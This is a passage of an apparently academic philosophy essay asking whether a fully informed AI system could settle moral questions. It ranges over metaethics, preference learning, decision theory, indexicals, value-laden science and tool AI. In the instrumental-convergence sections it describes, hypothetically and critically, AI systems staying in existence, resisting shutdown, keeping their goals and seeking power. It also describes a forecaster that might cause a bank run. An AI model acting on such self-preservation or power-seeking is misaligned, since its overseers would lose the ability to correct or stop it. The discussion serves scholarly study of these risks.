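In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this theory of reference by adapting Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Putnam imagined a planet whose rivers and lakes contain a different chemical, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. The inhabitants call it "water", and Putnam argued that they aren't making a mistake, because their word means something different from ours.

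*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a version of the thought experiment in which a property such as producing the most happiness regulates the use of the word "good" on Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, the property is being an act that one could will as a universal law. Suppose a surgeon can save five patients by killing one innocent visitor for his organs, and that this really would produce the most happiness. The Earthlings call the operation good and the Twin Earthlings deny it. According to the causal theory, they are talking about different things, like people who use "water" for different liquids. But they certainly seem to disagree, since both communities use "good" to praise acts and to decide what to do.

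The fully informed system would find both properties. It could report that the operation is good in the Earth sense and not good in the other sense, and according to the causal theory, that report would leave nothing out. Hospital staff deciding whether to allow the operation would still want to know which sense to go by.

Naturalists have several replies. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the story leaves out too much, and that the impression of disagreement weakens when the details are filled in. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses the reply that naturalists should simply accept that the two communities do not disagree. Others doubt that intuitions about such remote cases are reliable, though Horgan and Timmons defend theirs against one such attack in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

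*Return to Moral Twin Earth* also suggests a compromise that combines naturalism about moral judgements with the view that the last "ought" before action expresses a decision rather than describing anything. The Earthlings and Twin Earthlings could then describe different properties correctly and still be in conflict over whether to let the surgeon operate. This seems the most promising reply, but it concedes that the system could know which acts were good in each sense and the question of what to do would remain.

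### Harris on well-being

In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), the American writer Sam Harris defends a more popular version of the view that facts suffice. He argues that values are facts about the well-being of conscious creatures, which depends on the state of their brains and of the world around them. He asks readers to imagine a universe in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. He argues that this universe is bad if anything is, that any change that relieves the misery is an improvement, and that science can in principle find out which changes do so.

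Critics object that Harris assumes the value of well-being rather than discovering it. A scientist may show that a policy makes people happier, but cannot show by the same methods that happiness is what matters. Harris answers that every science rests on such assumptions. Doctors take for granted that health is worth having, and scientists cannot use evidence to persuade someone who doesn't value evidence.

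The comparison with medicine helps Harris's critics as much as it helps him. Doctors can learn from medical research how to keep a patient alive, but not whether a dying man should accept three more weeks of life with constant nausea. If "good" simply means "good for well-being", Harris has to answer Moore's objection. If goodness turns out to be well-being as water turned out to be H2O, he needs a theory of reference like Boyd's, and then he also faces the Moral Twin Earth objection. If he is only asking everyone to accept a very plausible starting point, most people will, but someone would still have to supply it to the fully informed system.

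The universe of total misery is also an unusually easy case, because it is bad according to nearly every moral theory. In a famine where some families must wait for food, people who agree that well-being matters may still disagree about whether to feed the weakest first or save the greatest number, and about whether a family that shared its grain last year deserves food sooner.

### Further facts, attitudes and errors

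Derek Parfit and David Enoch, among the leading defenders of non-naturalism in recent decades, thought that moral facts exist but are not natural facts. Suikkanen illustrates the view with a story in which God creates every object in our world, with all its natural properties. On the non-naturalist view, nothing is right or wrong yet, because God still has to create the moral properties and the laws that connect them with the natural ones.

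"All the facts" is therefore ambiguous. The complete record contains all the non-moral facts, but Parfit and Enoch think there are moral facts as well. Enoch thinks facts about what we ought to do are just too different from natural facts to be the same. Parfit argued that if a moral claim and a natural claim stated the same fact, a sentence equating them would be trivial, whereas "to be right is to produce the most happiness" would be a substantial discovery. Naturalists reply that "water is H2O" was also a substantial discovery, even though water and H2O are the same thing.

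Non-naturalists have trouble explaining why moral facts never vary independently of natural ones. A naturalist can say that moral facts simply are natural facts. McPherson, in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, concludes that non-naturalists have few attractive answers. Enoch answers that moral laws connect the two kinds of fact, like the laws in the creation story, though one can then ask why those laws hold in every possible world.

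The fully informed system's record would include the causes of every moral belief, from evolution to each person's upbringing. If non-natural moral facts cause nothing, they would not be among those causes. The system could then know about them, if at all, only through the kind of reflection that most non-naturalists rely on.

Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard think that someone who calls torture wrong is expressing an attitude such as disapproval, or a plan not to torture, rather than reporting a fact, natural or otherwise. Gibbard imagines a person with a "hyperplan", who has decided what to do in every possible situation. Suikkanen reports that Gibbard agrees with Jackson that being what one ought to do is then a natural property, that of being the planned act for the circumstances. An expressivist can therefore accept that the record leaves no fact out.

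The system has no plans, though. It could state the hyperplan of anyone who had one, and say which acts that person would call wrong. If two people had different hyperplans, it could not judge either correct, because on Gibbard's view that would mean adopting the plan. R. M. Hare said that people who call an act "wrong" with no inclination to avoid it are using the word in inverted commas, and the system could use it only in that way.

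Expressivists may disagree about whether the missing attitude has to involve feeling. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes a test for whether an AI system has its own ethics. The test does not require consciousness, but the AI must be able to work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. The fully informed system fails because it intends nothing, but a similar system with plans and no feelings might pass.

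Error theorists, most famously J. L. Mackie, agree with realists that moral claims are attempts to state facts, but think there are no such facts. On this view, the system would not be missing any moral facts, would be right to deny that any act is wrong, and could explain why people still think some acts are.

Jackson and Pettit treat Mackie's view as the claim that no property fits the place of "right" in folk morality. Whether that is true depends on how good the fit has to be. If an act counts as right only if merely believing it right guarantees a desire to do it, perhaps nothing is right. Jackson and Pettit would rather relax the requirement, as physicists stopped requiring atoms to be indivisible when they found that atoms could be split. They add that Mackie himself spent the second part of his book on ordinary ethical questions.

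| View | Does the record leave out any moral facts? | What would the system need in order to judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson's naturalism | No, they follow from the record and the meanings of moral words | The property that fits the word "right" |
| Cornell realism | It leaves out the moral words but includes everything that makes up the moral facts | The property that regulates the use of "good" |
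| Non-naturalism | Yes | Some way of knowing further facts |
| Expressivism | No | An attitude or plan of its own |
| Error theory | No, because there are none | Nothing would help, because no act is right or wrong |

### Knowing what people value

The record includes what every person wants, chooses and admires. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people do desire it. Moore replied that "desirable" means what people ought to desire, and that people sometimes desire bad things. For example, crowds once enjoyed public executions.

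Engineers who train AI systems on human preferences face a practical version of this problem. In one common method, people say which of two answers from a system they prefer, and the engineers train the system to produce answers like the preferred ones. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that these data do not establish what anyone ought to choose. A person may pick an answer out of a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim or a wish to conform, or because they misunderstood the options or want to influence the system's later behaviour. The data look the same in every case, and Spizzirri concludes that no amount of further behavioural data will resolve the ambiguity.

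It is hard to tell from a choice why someone made it, because our knowledge of psychology is incomplete. The fully informed system doesn't have this problem, since it knows every motive and every misunderstanding. But it would still face the gap between what people value, for whatever reasons, and what is valuable. Spizzirri's argument about that gap rests on Hume's law, so it is no stronger against a naturalist than the law itself, and the law allows moral facts to be natural facts.

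Spizzirri also considers engineers who assume that each person has a utility function, a numerical ranking of all outcomes, and use the data to estimate it. He replies that this assumption is a moral commitment. If the engineers claim only that the numbers summarise what people choose, they are making a claim about psychology. They make the moral commitment when they decide that the system ought to maximise the numbers.

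A naturalist can agree that valuing a thing does not make it valuable and still think that the record is enough to determine which things are valuable. For centuries doctors bled their patients, and many of the patients were grateful. A complete record would show that these patients valued the treatment and that it usually did them harm. The naturalist thinks the system could likewise compare what people value with the facts about what is good.

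The comparison works for bleeding because doctors and their patients agreed that the treatment was supposed to restore health. People disagree about what a prison sentence is supposed to achieve. Some think it should prevent crime, and others think it should give criminals what they deserve, whether or not that prevents crime. To find out whether a prison sentence is good, the system would first have to identify the property that "good" names. Jackson would have it look for the property that best fits what people believe about goodness, and Boyd would have it look for the property that regulates how they use the word. If people still applied the word by different standards after correcting every factual mistake, either search might find more than one property, and the system could not learn from the record which one should determine the sentence.

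## Choosing tools: what facts settle once a goal is given

If a judge specifies that the purpose of a prison sentence is to prevent crime, the system no longer has to determine which property "good" names. It has the facts about how each prisoner would behave after a sentence of any length, and how everyone who heard about the sentence would behave, so it could pick the sentence that would prevent the most crimes. That sentence would be best only relative to that purpose, and Wittgenstein said his big book would contain all such relative judgements of value.

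The German philosopher Immanuel Kant called an instruction of this sort a hypothetical imperative. It tells people that an action is good for some purpose that they have or might have. A categorical imperative would require an action whatever anyone's purposes were. In *On Moral Principles*, an extract from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant remarks that every science has a practical part, which tells people how to reach ends that the science shows to be possible. He calls these instructions imperatives of skill, and they leave aside whether the end is good. The fully informed system knows both a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one, which Kant considers equally valuable in that each serves its purpose perfectly.

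Suppose the poisoner has decided to kill his aunt, and arsenic is the only thing within his reach that would work. The system can report this fact without claiming that he ought to buy arsenic or that he would be irrational to ignore the fact, so it doesn't need to resolve what reason requires of him. Kant thought that anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means, so far as reason governs him. Philosophers disagree about what this requires of the poisoner. Some think that because he wills the death, he ought to buy arsenic. Others think he ought either to buy arsenic or to give up his plan, which avoids the odd result that a man can acquire a duty to buy poison just by deciding to murder someone. Either way, the requirement to take the means to one's ends is itself an "ought", and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that Kant misunderstood what kind of authority it has.

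### The same facts with different goals

Decision theorists describe a goal with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to the outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose a council can either build a road through a wood or leave the wood alone, and the system knows exactly what would follow from each choice. One utility function can still favour building the road, another leaving the wood alone, and a third neither.

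| Utility function | Road built | Wood left alone | Act ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver's | 1 | 0 | A |
| The reverse | 0 | 1 | B |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | Neither, they tie |

The facts about the road and the wood are the same in every row. If the outcomes were uncertain, a decision theorist would calculate an act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an agent can maximise expected utility with any ranking of outcomes. Bostrom (2012) takes a similar view of intelligence in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he uses the word to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. Since a search for the best plan can serve any goal, he concludes that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any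 final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

We can describe the fully informed system as having the flat utility function or none. Either way, nothing would favour the road or the wood.

### Two drugs and a single dose

Facts can still do a great deal once people agree on even a rough goal. Take 100 patients with the same disease. Drug A would cure 90 of them and kill the other 10. Drug B would cure 60 and leave 40 ill, but kill nobody. A hospital that has to give everyone the same drug must decide how bad a death is compared with how good a cure is. If a cure counts as 1, staying ill as 0 and a death as −*d*, the totals are:

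Drug A: (90 × 1) − (10 × *d*) = 90 − 10*d*

Drug B: (60 × 1) + (40 × 0) = 60

Drug A is better if 90 − 10*d* is more than 60, so *d* must be less than 3. A doctor who thinks a death is twice as bad as a cure is good (*d* = 2) should choose A, and one who thinks it ten times as bad (*d* = 10) should choose B. Another trial would not help them agree, since they already accept the same figures. The complete record includes the value of *d* each doctor and patient has in mind, but not the value the hospital ought to use. Even adding up the results for different patients is a choice that someone has to defend.

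The doctors face this problem because they can't tell in advance which patients A would kill, but the fully informed system can. It would recommend A for the 90 patients whom A cures and B for the other 10, some of whom may recover. At least 90 people get better and nobody dies of the treatment. No patient does worse than he would if the hospital gave everyone A or gave everyone B. The size of *d* no longer matters, provided that being cured is better than being ill and being ill is better than being dead. Two doctors who disagree about *d* can therefore agree on this plan, and more facts could probably settle some other disputes that look moral in the same way.

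We can calculate what the extra knowledge is worth. Bostrom notes that in formal models, the value of information is the expected value of the best decision made with it, minus that of the best decision made without it. If *d* is 2, the hospital would have chosen A and scored 70, so knowing how each patient will respond is worth at least 20 cures. If *d* is 10, it would have chosen B and scored 60, so the knowledge is worth at least 30. A system with a flat utility function scores every decision the same, so by this measure even the complete record is worth nothing to it.

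A poisoner would value the list of which patients respond to which treatments as much as the hospital does, but he would use it to give A to the ten patients it kills.

In the two-drug case, the problem came from ignorance, but it can also come from scarcity. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients, each of whom will recover if he gets all of it and die if he doesn't. The record might still help by showing that there is a second dose across town, or that one of the patients would refuse treatment. If it shows nothing like that, the system can predict exactly what will happen in either case, but someone still has to choose which patient gets the dose.

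Say one man is 40 and would live another forty years. The other is 45, has a weak heart and would live another twenty, but he arrived first and supports a disabled son. A hospital that wants to save the most years of life will treat the younger man, and one that treats patients in order of arrival will treat the older. The system knows all these facts, but each one counts in someone's favour only under a rule that makes it relevant. Hospitals sometimes consider drawing lots so that everyone has an equal chance. That is awkward for the system, because it already knows who would win, so agreeing to the draw would amount to picking the winner. Governments face conflicts like this on a much larger scale.

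### Tools that are useful for almost any goal

If some things are useful for every goal, perhaps the system could choose those before anyone gives it one. A driver who hasn't decided where to go, for example, can still sensibly fill the tank.

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of nearly any design would have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals would raise the chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's reasoning, and getting better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal was to calculate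 the digits of pi would have to keep running and could always use another computer. Bostrom thinks even the goal of making 32 paperclips might lead a machine to keep gathering resources, if it had no better use for them than repeatedly checking that it had made exactly 32.

The thesis has exceptions. A machine whose only goal was to be switched off would have little use for survival. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may not need much intelligence, and Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after fixing itself permanently to a rock. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, accordingly limits the claim to the vast majority of possible goals, and to what those goals imply by default. It also explains that a machine will acquire useful tools if it keeps looking for the action that best achieves its goal, even if acquiring resources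 is not a separate goal.

There are infinitely many possible goals, so a claim about most of them requires some way of counting them. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post introducing a mathematical treatment, treats whether "most" agents would resist being switched off as a question of probability. The relevant probability is that avoiding shutdown would be best for an agent, given what we believe beforehand about its utility function. Tarsney similarly imagines drawing a utility function at random, on assumptions meant to express complete ignorance. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must leave the probability unchanged, so no outcome is favoured in advance, and every region of possible utility functions must have some chance of being drawn.

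A small case shows how this can favour keeping options open. Suppose there are three outcomes, *x*, *y* and *z*, with no ties, and all six possible orders of preference are equally likely. An agent can settle for *x* now, or wait and choose between *y* and *z* later. It should settle for *x* in the two orders that rank *x* first, and wait in the other four.

But this depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If getting *x* by day and getting *x* by night count as two outcomes, and the agent can choose between them, then settling for *x* and waiting each lead to two outcomes, so waiting no longer has an advantage. It may well be true that hardly any agent would care much about the difference between day and night, but that is a belief about which goals are likely, and the method was supposed to work without such beliefs.

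Philosophers have recently disagreed about how much of Bostrom's thesis is right. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also selects desires at random and finds that rational agents would then be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving their desires, and having more choices later. According to Tarsney, Gallow does not think that seeking power in general belongs on the list. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow told a critic of a draft that he had used the most natural distribution of desires he could think of, and asked which other distribution defenders of the thesis preferred. The request is fair, and defenders need to answer it, since engineers and training processes don't give machines goals at random.

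Tarsney defends part of the thesis. He argues that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but that without knowing an agent's final goals we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. The thesis lets us predict more when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. With absolute power, an agent could bring about any outcome, including its favourite, so no other option could do better, whatever its utility function. This assumes that the outcomes don't include how the agent got there, since an agent that wants never to have ruled over other people can't achieve that by ruling over them.

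Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same kind of point about ordinary people. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So we can't conclude that agents will pursue something, let alone by any means, just because it would be useful for many goals. A defender of the argument could answer that a randomly drawn goal is unlikely to include such scruples. But the argument then depends even more on whether random draws are a good guide to the goals agents will have.

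Others object to particular parts of the thesis. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler wrote with a colleague, denies that rational agents must preserve their goals, since an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. Similarly, on one view of the poisoner's case, he satisfies reason just as well by giving up his plan as by buying the arsenic. The objection seems strongest when a goal lapses, but a woman who wants to write a novel and knowingly takes a pill that will end her interest in writing does seem to be acting against a goal she still has. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom also needs an account of promoting a goal, and that two existing accounts, one based on raising probabilities and one on fit, do not support the dangerous versions of his conclusion.

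None of this gives the fully informed system a reason to acquire anything. An agent with a flat utility function would be indifferent between having a tool and lacking it, even if the tool were useful for every goal. The undecided driver fills the tank because she wants to go somewhere. The system would prepare today for whatever goal someone will give it tomorrow only if it already wanted that goal to succeed. It also doesn't need the thesis to predict what other agents will do, because people count possible goals when they don't know what an agent wants, and the system knows what everyone wants.

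### Knowing which one you are

Even with a goal, the system might be unable to use its tools, because it might not know which thing in the world it is, and that knowledge is neither a goal nor a feeling. The American philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time Perry went round the counter, until he realised that he was the shopper he was looking for.

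In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes how he believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but stopped looking for the shopper only when he came to believe something he would put as "I am making a mess". If we replace "I" with "John Perry", we no longer explain why he stopped, unless we add that he believed he was John Perry. "Now" and "here" can be just as important. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may sit in his office until he realises that it starts now. Two lost campers can agree about which sentences in a guidebook are true and still disagree about where they are.

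Even a plan of the shop and the position of every trolley would not have been enough for Perry to catch himself. Lewis (1979) shows why in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, with the example of two gods that Russell borrowed for her work on Hume's law. Each god knows every proposition that is true of their world, but not whether he is the one throwing down manna from the tallest mountain or the one throwing down thunderbolts from the coldest.

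A small addition to Lewis's story shows why this matters for action. Suppose both gods want to feed a starving village, and the same sweep of the arm throws manna from the tallest mountain and thunderbolts from the other. Each knows that the god on the tallest mountain should sweep his arm and that the other should keep still, but neither knows whether to move because neither knows which god he is.

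The fully informed system could be in the same position. Imagine two copies of it in two hospital wards, each connected to a screen that shows the nurses which drug to give. The patient in the east ward needs drug A, which would kill the patient in the west ward. Both copies know this and know what each screen should show, but a copy cannot put the right answer on its own screen unless it knows which ward it is in.

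Lewis uses another of Perry's characters to discuss how someone might get this knowledge. Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. Reading helps him only in combination with what he perceives. If the books show that exactly one person in the world has a view like his, and that this person is Lingens on the sixth floor, he can work out who and where he is. Lewis suggests that the gods may be worse off than Lingens, because they see every part of their world equally well and cannot tell where they are seeing it from. More information of the same kind would not help them.

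A simple remedy may be to connect each copy of the system to a camera in its own ward and mark that camera's pictures as coming from there. A thermostat needs no idea of where it is, because its sensor and switch serve the same house. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, describes people and animals in a similar way. A man in a bar who sees a full mug in front of him can reach out and drink from it without an inner word for "I", because seeing normally tells him about things near him and reaching normally affects those same things.

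Philosophers disagree about whether the gods lack knowledge of a fact. Lewis thinks of a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so learning a proposition narrows down which world one lives in. The gods have already narrowed it down to one. But a god still cannot correctly ascribe to himself the properties that distinguish him from the other god, such as living on the tallest mountain. Some philosophers would answer that there is a second possible world, just like the first except that the gods have changed places, and that neither god knows which of these worlds is his. Lewis replies that even if a god knew which world was his, he still would not know which of its two mountains he lived on.

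Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that examples like these give no reason to revise ordinary theories of what people believe. On a view like theirs, Perry's mistake resembles any failure to recognise one person under two descriptions, such as wanting to telephone the dean without realising that the dean is Frank's neighbour. This account is plausible for the shopper, who did not know that the man with the torn sack was John Perry, but it is harder to apply to the gods, who already know every truth of that sort.

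The sentence "I am in the east ward" contains no moral word, but it isn't true or false until somebody says it, and it would be true if one copy of the system said it and false if the other did. A book written for every reader therefore can't include it. If a fact has to be the same for everyone, the complete record omits nothing. Lewis compares such a record to a portable map with no dot marking its own location. The map is accurate, but a walker must also look around to work out where they are on it.

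Lewis thinks desires can be about oneself in the same way. The gods might approve of everything in their world and not care which of them they were. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but there would be no new proposition that he wanted to be true. The two men who need the single dose do care which of them they are. If the 40-year-old had lost his memory, he could read both sets of medical notes, learn that the hospital had chosen the man with more years left to live, and still not know whether to be relieved.

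## Supplying the facts and leaving the goals to others

A hospital could use the fully informed system without giving it a goal. The doctors would choose the goal, and the system would predict the results of each treatment. The German sociologist Max Weber defended a similar division of labour between social scientists and politicians in a 1904 essay on objectivity.

Weber thought a scientist could do a lot to help someone make a decision. She can tell him whether his means would achieve his end, what else they would bring about, and how much of the other things he values he would have to give up. She can also show him which principles his aims presuppose, and whether they are consistent. Suppose a minister wants cheap bread for the towns and high incomes for farmers. An economist can tell him that a tariff on grain would raise both farm incomes and the price of a loaf. Weber left it to the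 minister's conscience to decide whether the farmers matter more than the townspeople. He wrote that an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do, only what he can do and, in some circumstances, what he wants to do.

An adviser who tells people what they want can change their goals without prescribing any. For example, a man who believes that nobody should ever break the law may give up that principle when he learns that it would have required him to return escaped slaves.

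In his 1917 Munich lecture "Science as a Vocation", Weber compared the conflict between ultimate values to a struggle between gods, which no science could settle. Moral naturalists would disagree, since they think inquiry can discover what is good. But they could still accept leaving the goals to others if they doubted that the adviser was the right person to set them. It is harder to say whether anyone can give advice without relying on goals of their own.

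### How sure an adviser has to be

A scientist who tells a company that its drug is safe has usually tested only a sample, so she may be wrong. The American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the evidence she needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had insisted on being that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough to set it off. On his view, no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one makes a value judgement.

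Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. In his example, the statement that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus does not specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the evidence might be good enough for a vet but not for a doctor. A scientist who accepts the statement once and for all will serve one of them badly, so she should instead report its probability and let each of them decide.

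A little algebra shows how this works. Let *b* be the benefit of using a good batch and *h* the harm of using a bad one, both compared with using none. If the probability that the batch is good is *p*, using it has the higher expected utility when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*, that is, when *p* > *h* / (*h* + *b*).

Suppose the benefit is 1 in both cases, and the harm is 9 for monkeys and 999 for children. The vet should use the batch if its chance of being good is above 90 per cent, and the doctor only if it is above 99.9 per cent. A scientist who reports a 99 per cent chance has told both of them what they need to know without having to compare harm to a child with harm to a monkey.

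Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that reporting a probability of 99 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 99 per cent, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that it isn't the scientist's job to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. A bookmaker can offer odds of four to one without first deciding whether a statement about his own confidence is true. But a scientist who writes a report has to put some number in it, and Jeffrey admitted that the difficulties with his view might be fatal.

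The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, takes Rudner's side and argues that values enter long before anyone calculates a probability. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin for two years, kept a fourth group as a control, and examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of scientists looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Pathologists who call too few doubtful growths cancerous make dioxin look safer than it is, which leads to weak regulation, while those who call too many cancerous make industry pay for unnecessary precautions. Douglas reports that officials used an industry-sponsored review of the slides to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

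She argues that scientists often can't follow the suggestion to estimate the uncertainty at each step and carry it through to the final result. Studies of rare diseases, for example, rely on death certificates, which are sometimes wrong, and nobody knows exactly how often they are wrong for a cancer such as soft-tissue sarcoma. Any estimate of the error may also be wrong, so the scientist still has to decide whether it is good enough.

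The fully informed system avoids nearly all of this. It knows whether the batch of vaccine contains live virus, so *p* is either 1 or 0, and the doctor and the vet can agree despite their different figures, as the doctors could in the case of the two drugs. Even without certainty, they would agree if better tests raised the probability from 99 to 99.95 per cent. Douglas herself allows that values may play little or no part where uncertainty is tiny.

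Some disagreement about the rats would remain, because part of it was about what should count as liver cancer. The system could describe every cell on the slides and predict what each growth would have done, but a regulator who wants a single cancer rate needs a definition, and a strict one would give a lower rate than a loose one. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right about Rudner's own argument but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results. For example, an adviser who may write only "likely" or "unlikely" has to decide what to call a probability of 55 per cent. The system could avoid such choices by giving the cancer rate under every possible definition, but the regulator would then need help using the list.

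### Which facts to report

Karl Popper used to say that he once began a lecture in Vienna by asking physics students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. The students asked what he wanted them to observe. Weber had similarly argued in his 1904 essay that even the smallest piece of reality has endlessly many features, and that only people's interests make a few of them worth knowing.

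The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that science aims at significant truths rather than truth as such, and that no standard of significance holds for everyone at all times. What counts as significant depends on what people are trying to do and what they are curious about. He compares scientific knowledge to maps. A geologist's map and a bus map of the same city can both be accurate but have hardly anything in common.

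Rudner knew of arguments like this but thought them too weak, because the usual reply was that scientists choose their problems before the science begins. That reply partly works here too, since the people who question the system can choose which facts they want. If a minister asks how many people a coal mine will employ in ten years, a single number answers her question. But she most needs an adviser when she doesn't know what to ask. If dust from the mine is damaging the lungs of children in a village she has never heard of, she won't ask about the village.

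The system could use the minister's own goals to select facts, reporting those that would lead her to a choice she ranks higher. If she cares about children's health, it will mention their lungs and leave out the number of pebbles in the car park. It doesn't need to rank anything itself. This seems to me the natural reading of Weber's proposal, but it assumes that her goals stay the same as she learns. After a week in the village, she might care about a place that she had thought of only as a source of coal. The visit would then be worthwhile by her new goals but perhaps a waste of time by her old ones, and the system has no ranking of its own to decide between them.

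The wording of the facts also matters. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that people, including doctors, were less willing to choose surgery for lung cancer when they read how many patients die than when they read the equivalent survival figures. A human adviser can plead that she didn't foresee the effect of her words, but the fully informed system would know in advance which true briefings would lead the minister to close the mine and which would lead her to keep it open. Since it has no preference between these outcomes, the rule its makers gave it for choosing and ordering its sentences would determine her choice.

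### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The American sociologist Robert Merton introduced the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, and one of his examples was a run on a sound bank. Customers who hear that the bank is about to fail take out their money, and the withdrawals make it fail.

Suppose the system has to publish a forecast of what share of a bank's depositors will withdraw their savings this week. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, depositors stay calm and 5 per cent withdraw. If it is 50 per cent or more, they panic and 95 per cent withdraw.

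| Published forecast | Share who then withdraw | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Yes |
| 30% | 5% | No |
| 60% | 95% | No |
| 95% | 95% | Yes |

Only forecasts of 5 and 95 per cent would be accurate, and they would be equally accurate. Nearly anyone would publish 5 per cent, because they would rather the bank survived. A system whose only goal was accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. It might even do harm if panicking depositors were easier to predict than calm ones, because its forecasts would then be more accurate if it started a panic.

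Knowing more doesn't help. The complete record includes what would follow from each forecast. If it covers the future, it also includes the forecast the system will publish, but only because something about the system's design determines that choice. For example, its makers might have told it to pick the lowest accurate figure.

Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, because depositors who believe the system knows everything may take its silence as a bad sign. The system could instead tell the bank's managers privately what each forecast would cause and let them choose. That leaves the goals to people, as Weber wanted, but the managers own shares in the bank and so have a personal stake in the choice.

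Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they hear it will be at least half full, leaving it 10 per cent full, and otherwise crowd onto it until it is 90 per cent full. The least inaccurate forecast is about 50 per cent, which is wrong by about 40 points. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this can't happen if people's response changes smoothly with the forecast. The road can't be less than 0 per cent full when the forecast is 0, or more than 100 per cent full when the forecast is 100, so the forecast and the result must be equal at some point from 0 to 100. They may be equal at more than one point, though, in which case more than one forecast would be accurate, as with the bank.

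### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that engineers could avoid many of the dangers of advanced AI by building tools instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. A "tool AI" would calculate which action would best serve some purpose and show the result to a person, who could ignore it.

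Karnofsky was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year. Drivers understand what "shortest route" means and can check the map, but a plan for curing a disease might have thousands of steps whose effects no doctor could foresee. The system would need a criterion for choosing which plans to show, and if that criterion left out something important, a doctor who approved the plan might do as much damage as a machine that carried it out. This is a good reason not to treat tools as automatically safe, but the distinction still has some value, because a person who reads a plan can at least refuse it.

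In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen added the economic objection that companies would keep turning tools into agents. He argued that a system that acts on its own is faster than one that has to wait for a person to approve each step, and that a system learns faster if it can choose its own experiments. So far companies have largely done as he predicted. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, says the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on agents that plan and act across almost all the tasks people perform.

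### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would answer questions by giving probabilities and would have no goals. LawZero compares it to an ideal scientist who understands the laws of nature but has no preference about how things turn out. One of LawZero's design principles is that scientific theories describe the world without prescribing what ought to be. Scientist AI would be much like the fully informed system, except that it would be uncertain about a great deal.

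*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how a Scientist AI is supposed to work. Engineers usually begin training a language model by having it imitate human writing, and they worry that it will also pick up human drives. A Scientist AI would instead learn from records that separate facts from claims. The records list measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as a report that somebody said something, such as that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor must then estimate whether each claim is true by looking for the best explanation of all the records together. If laboratories in many countries report that a compound dissolves in water, the simplest explanation is usually that it does.

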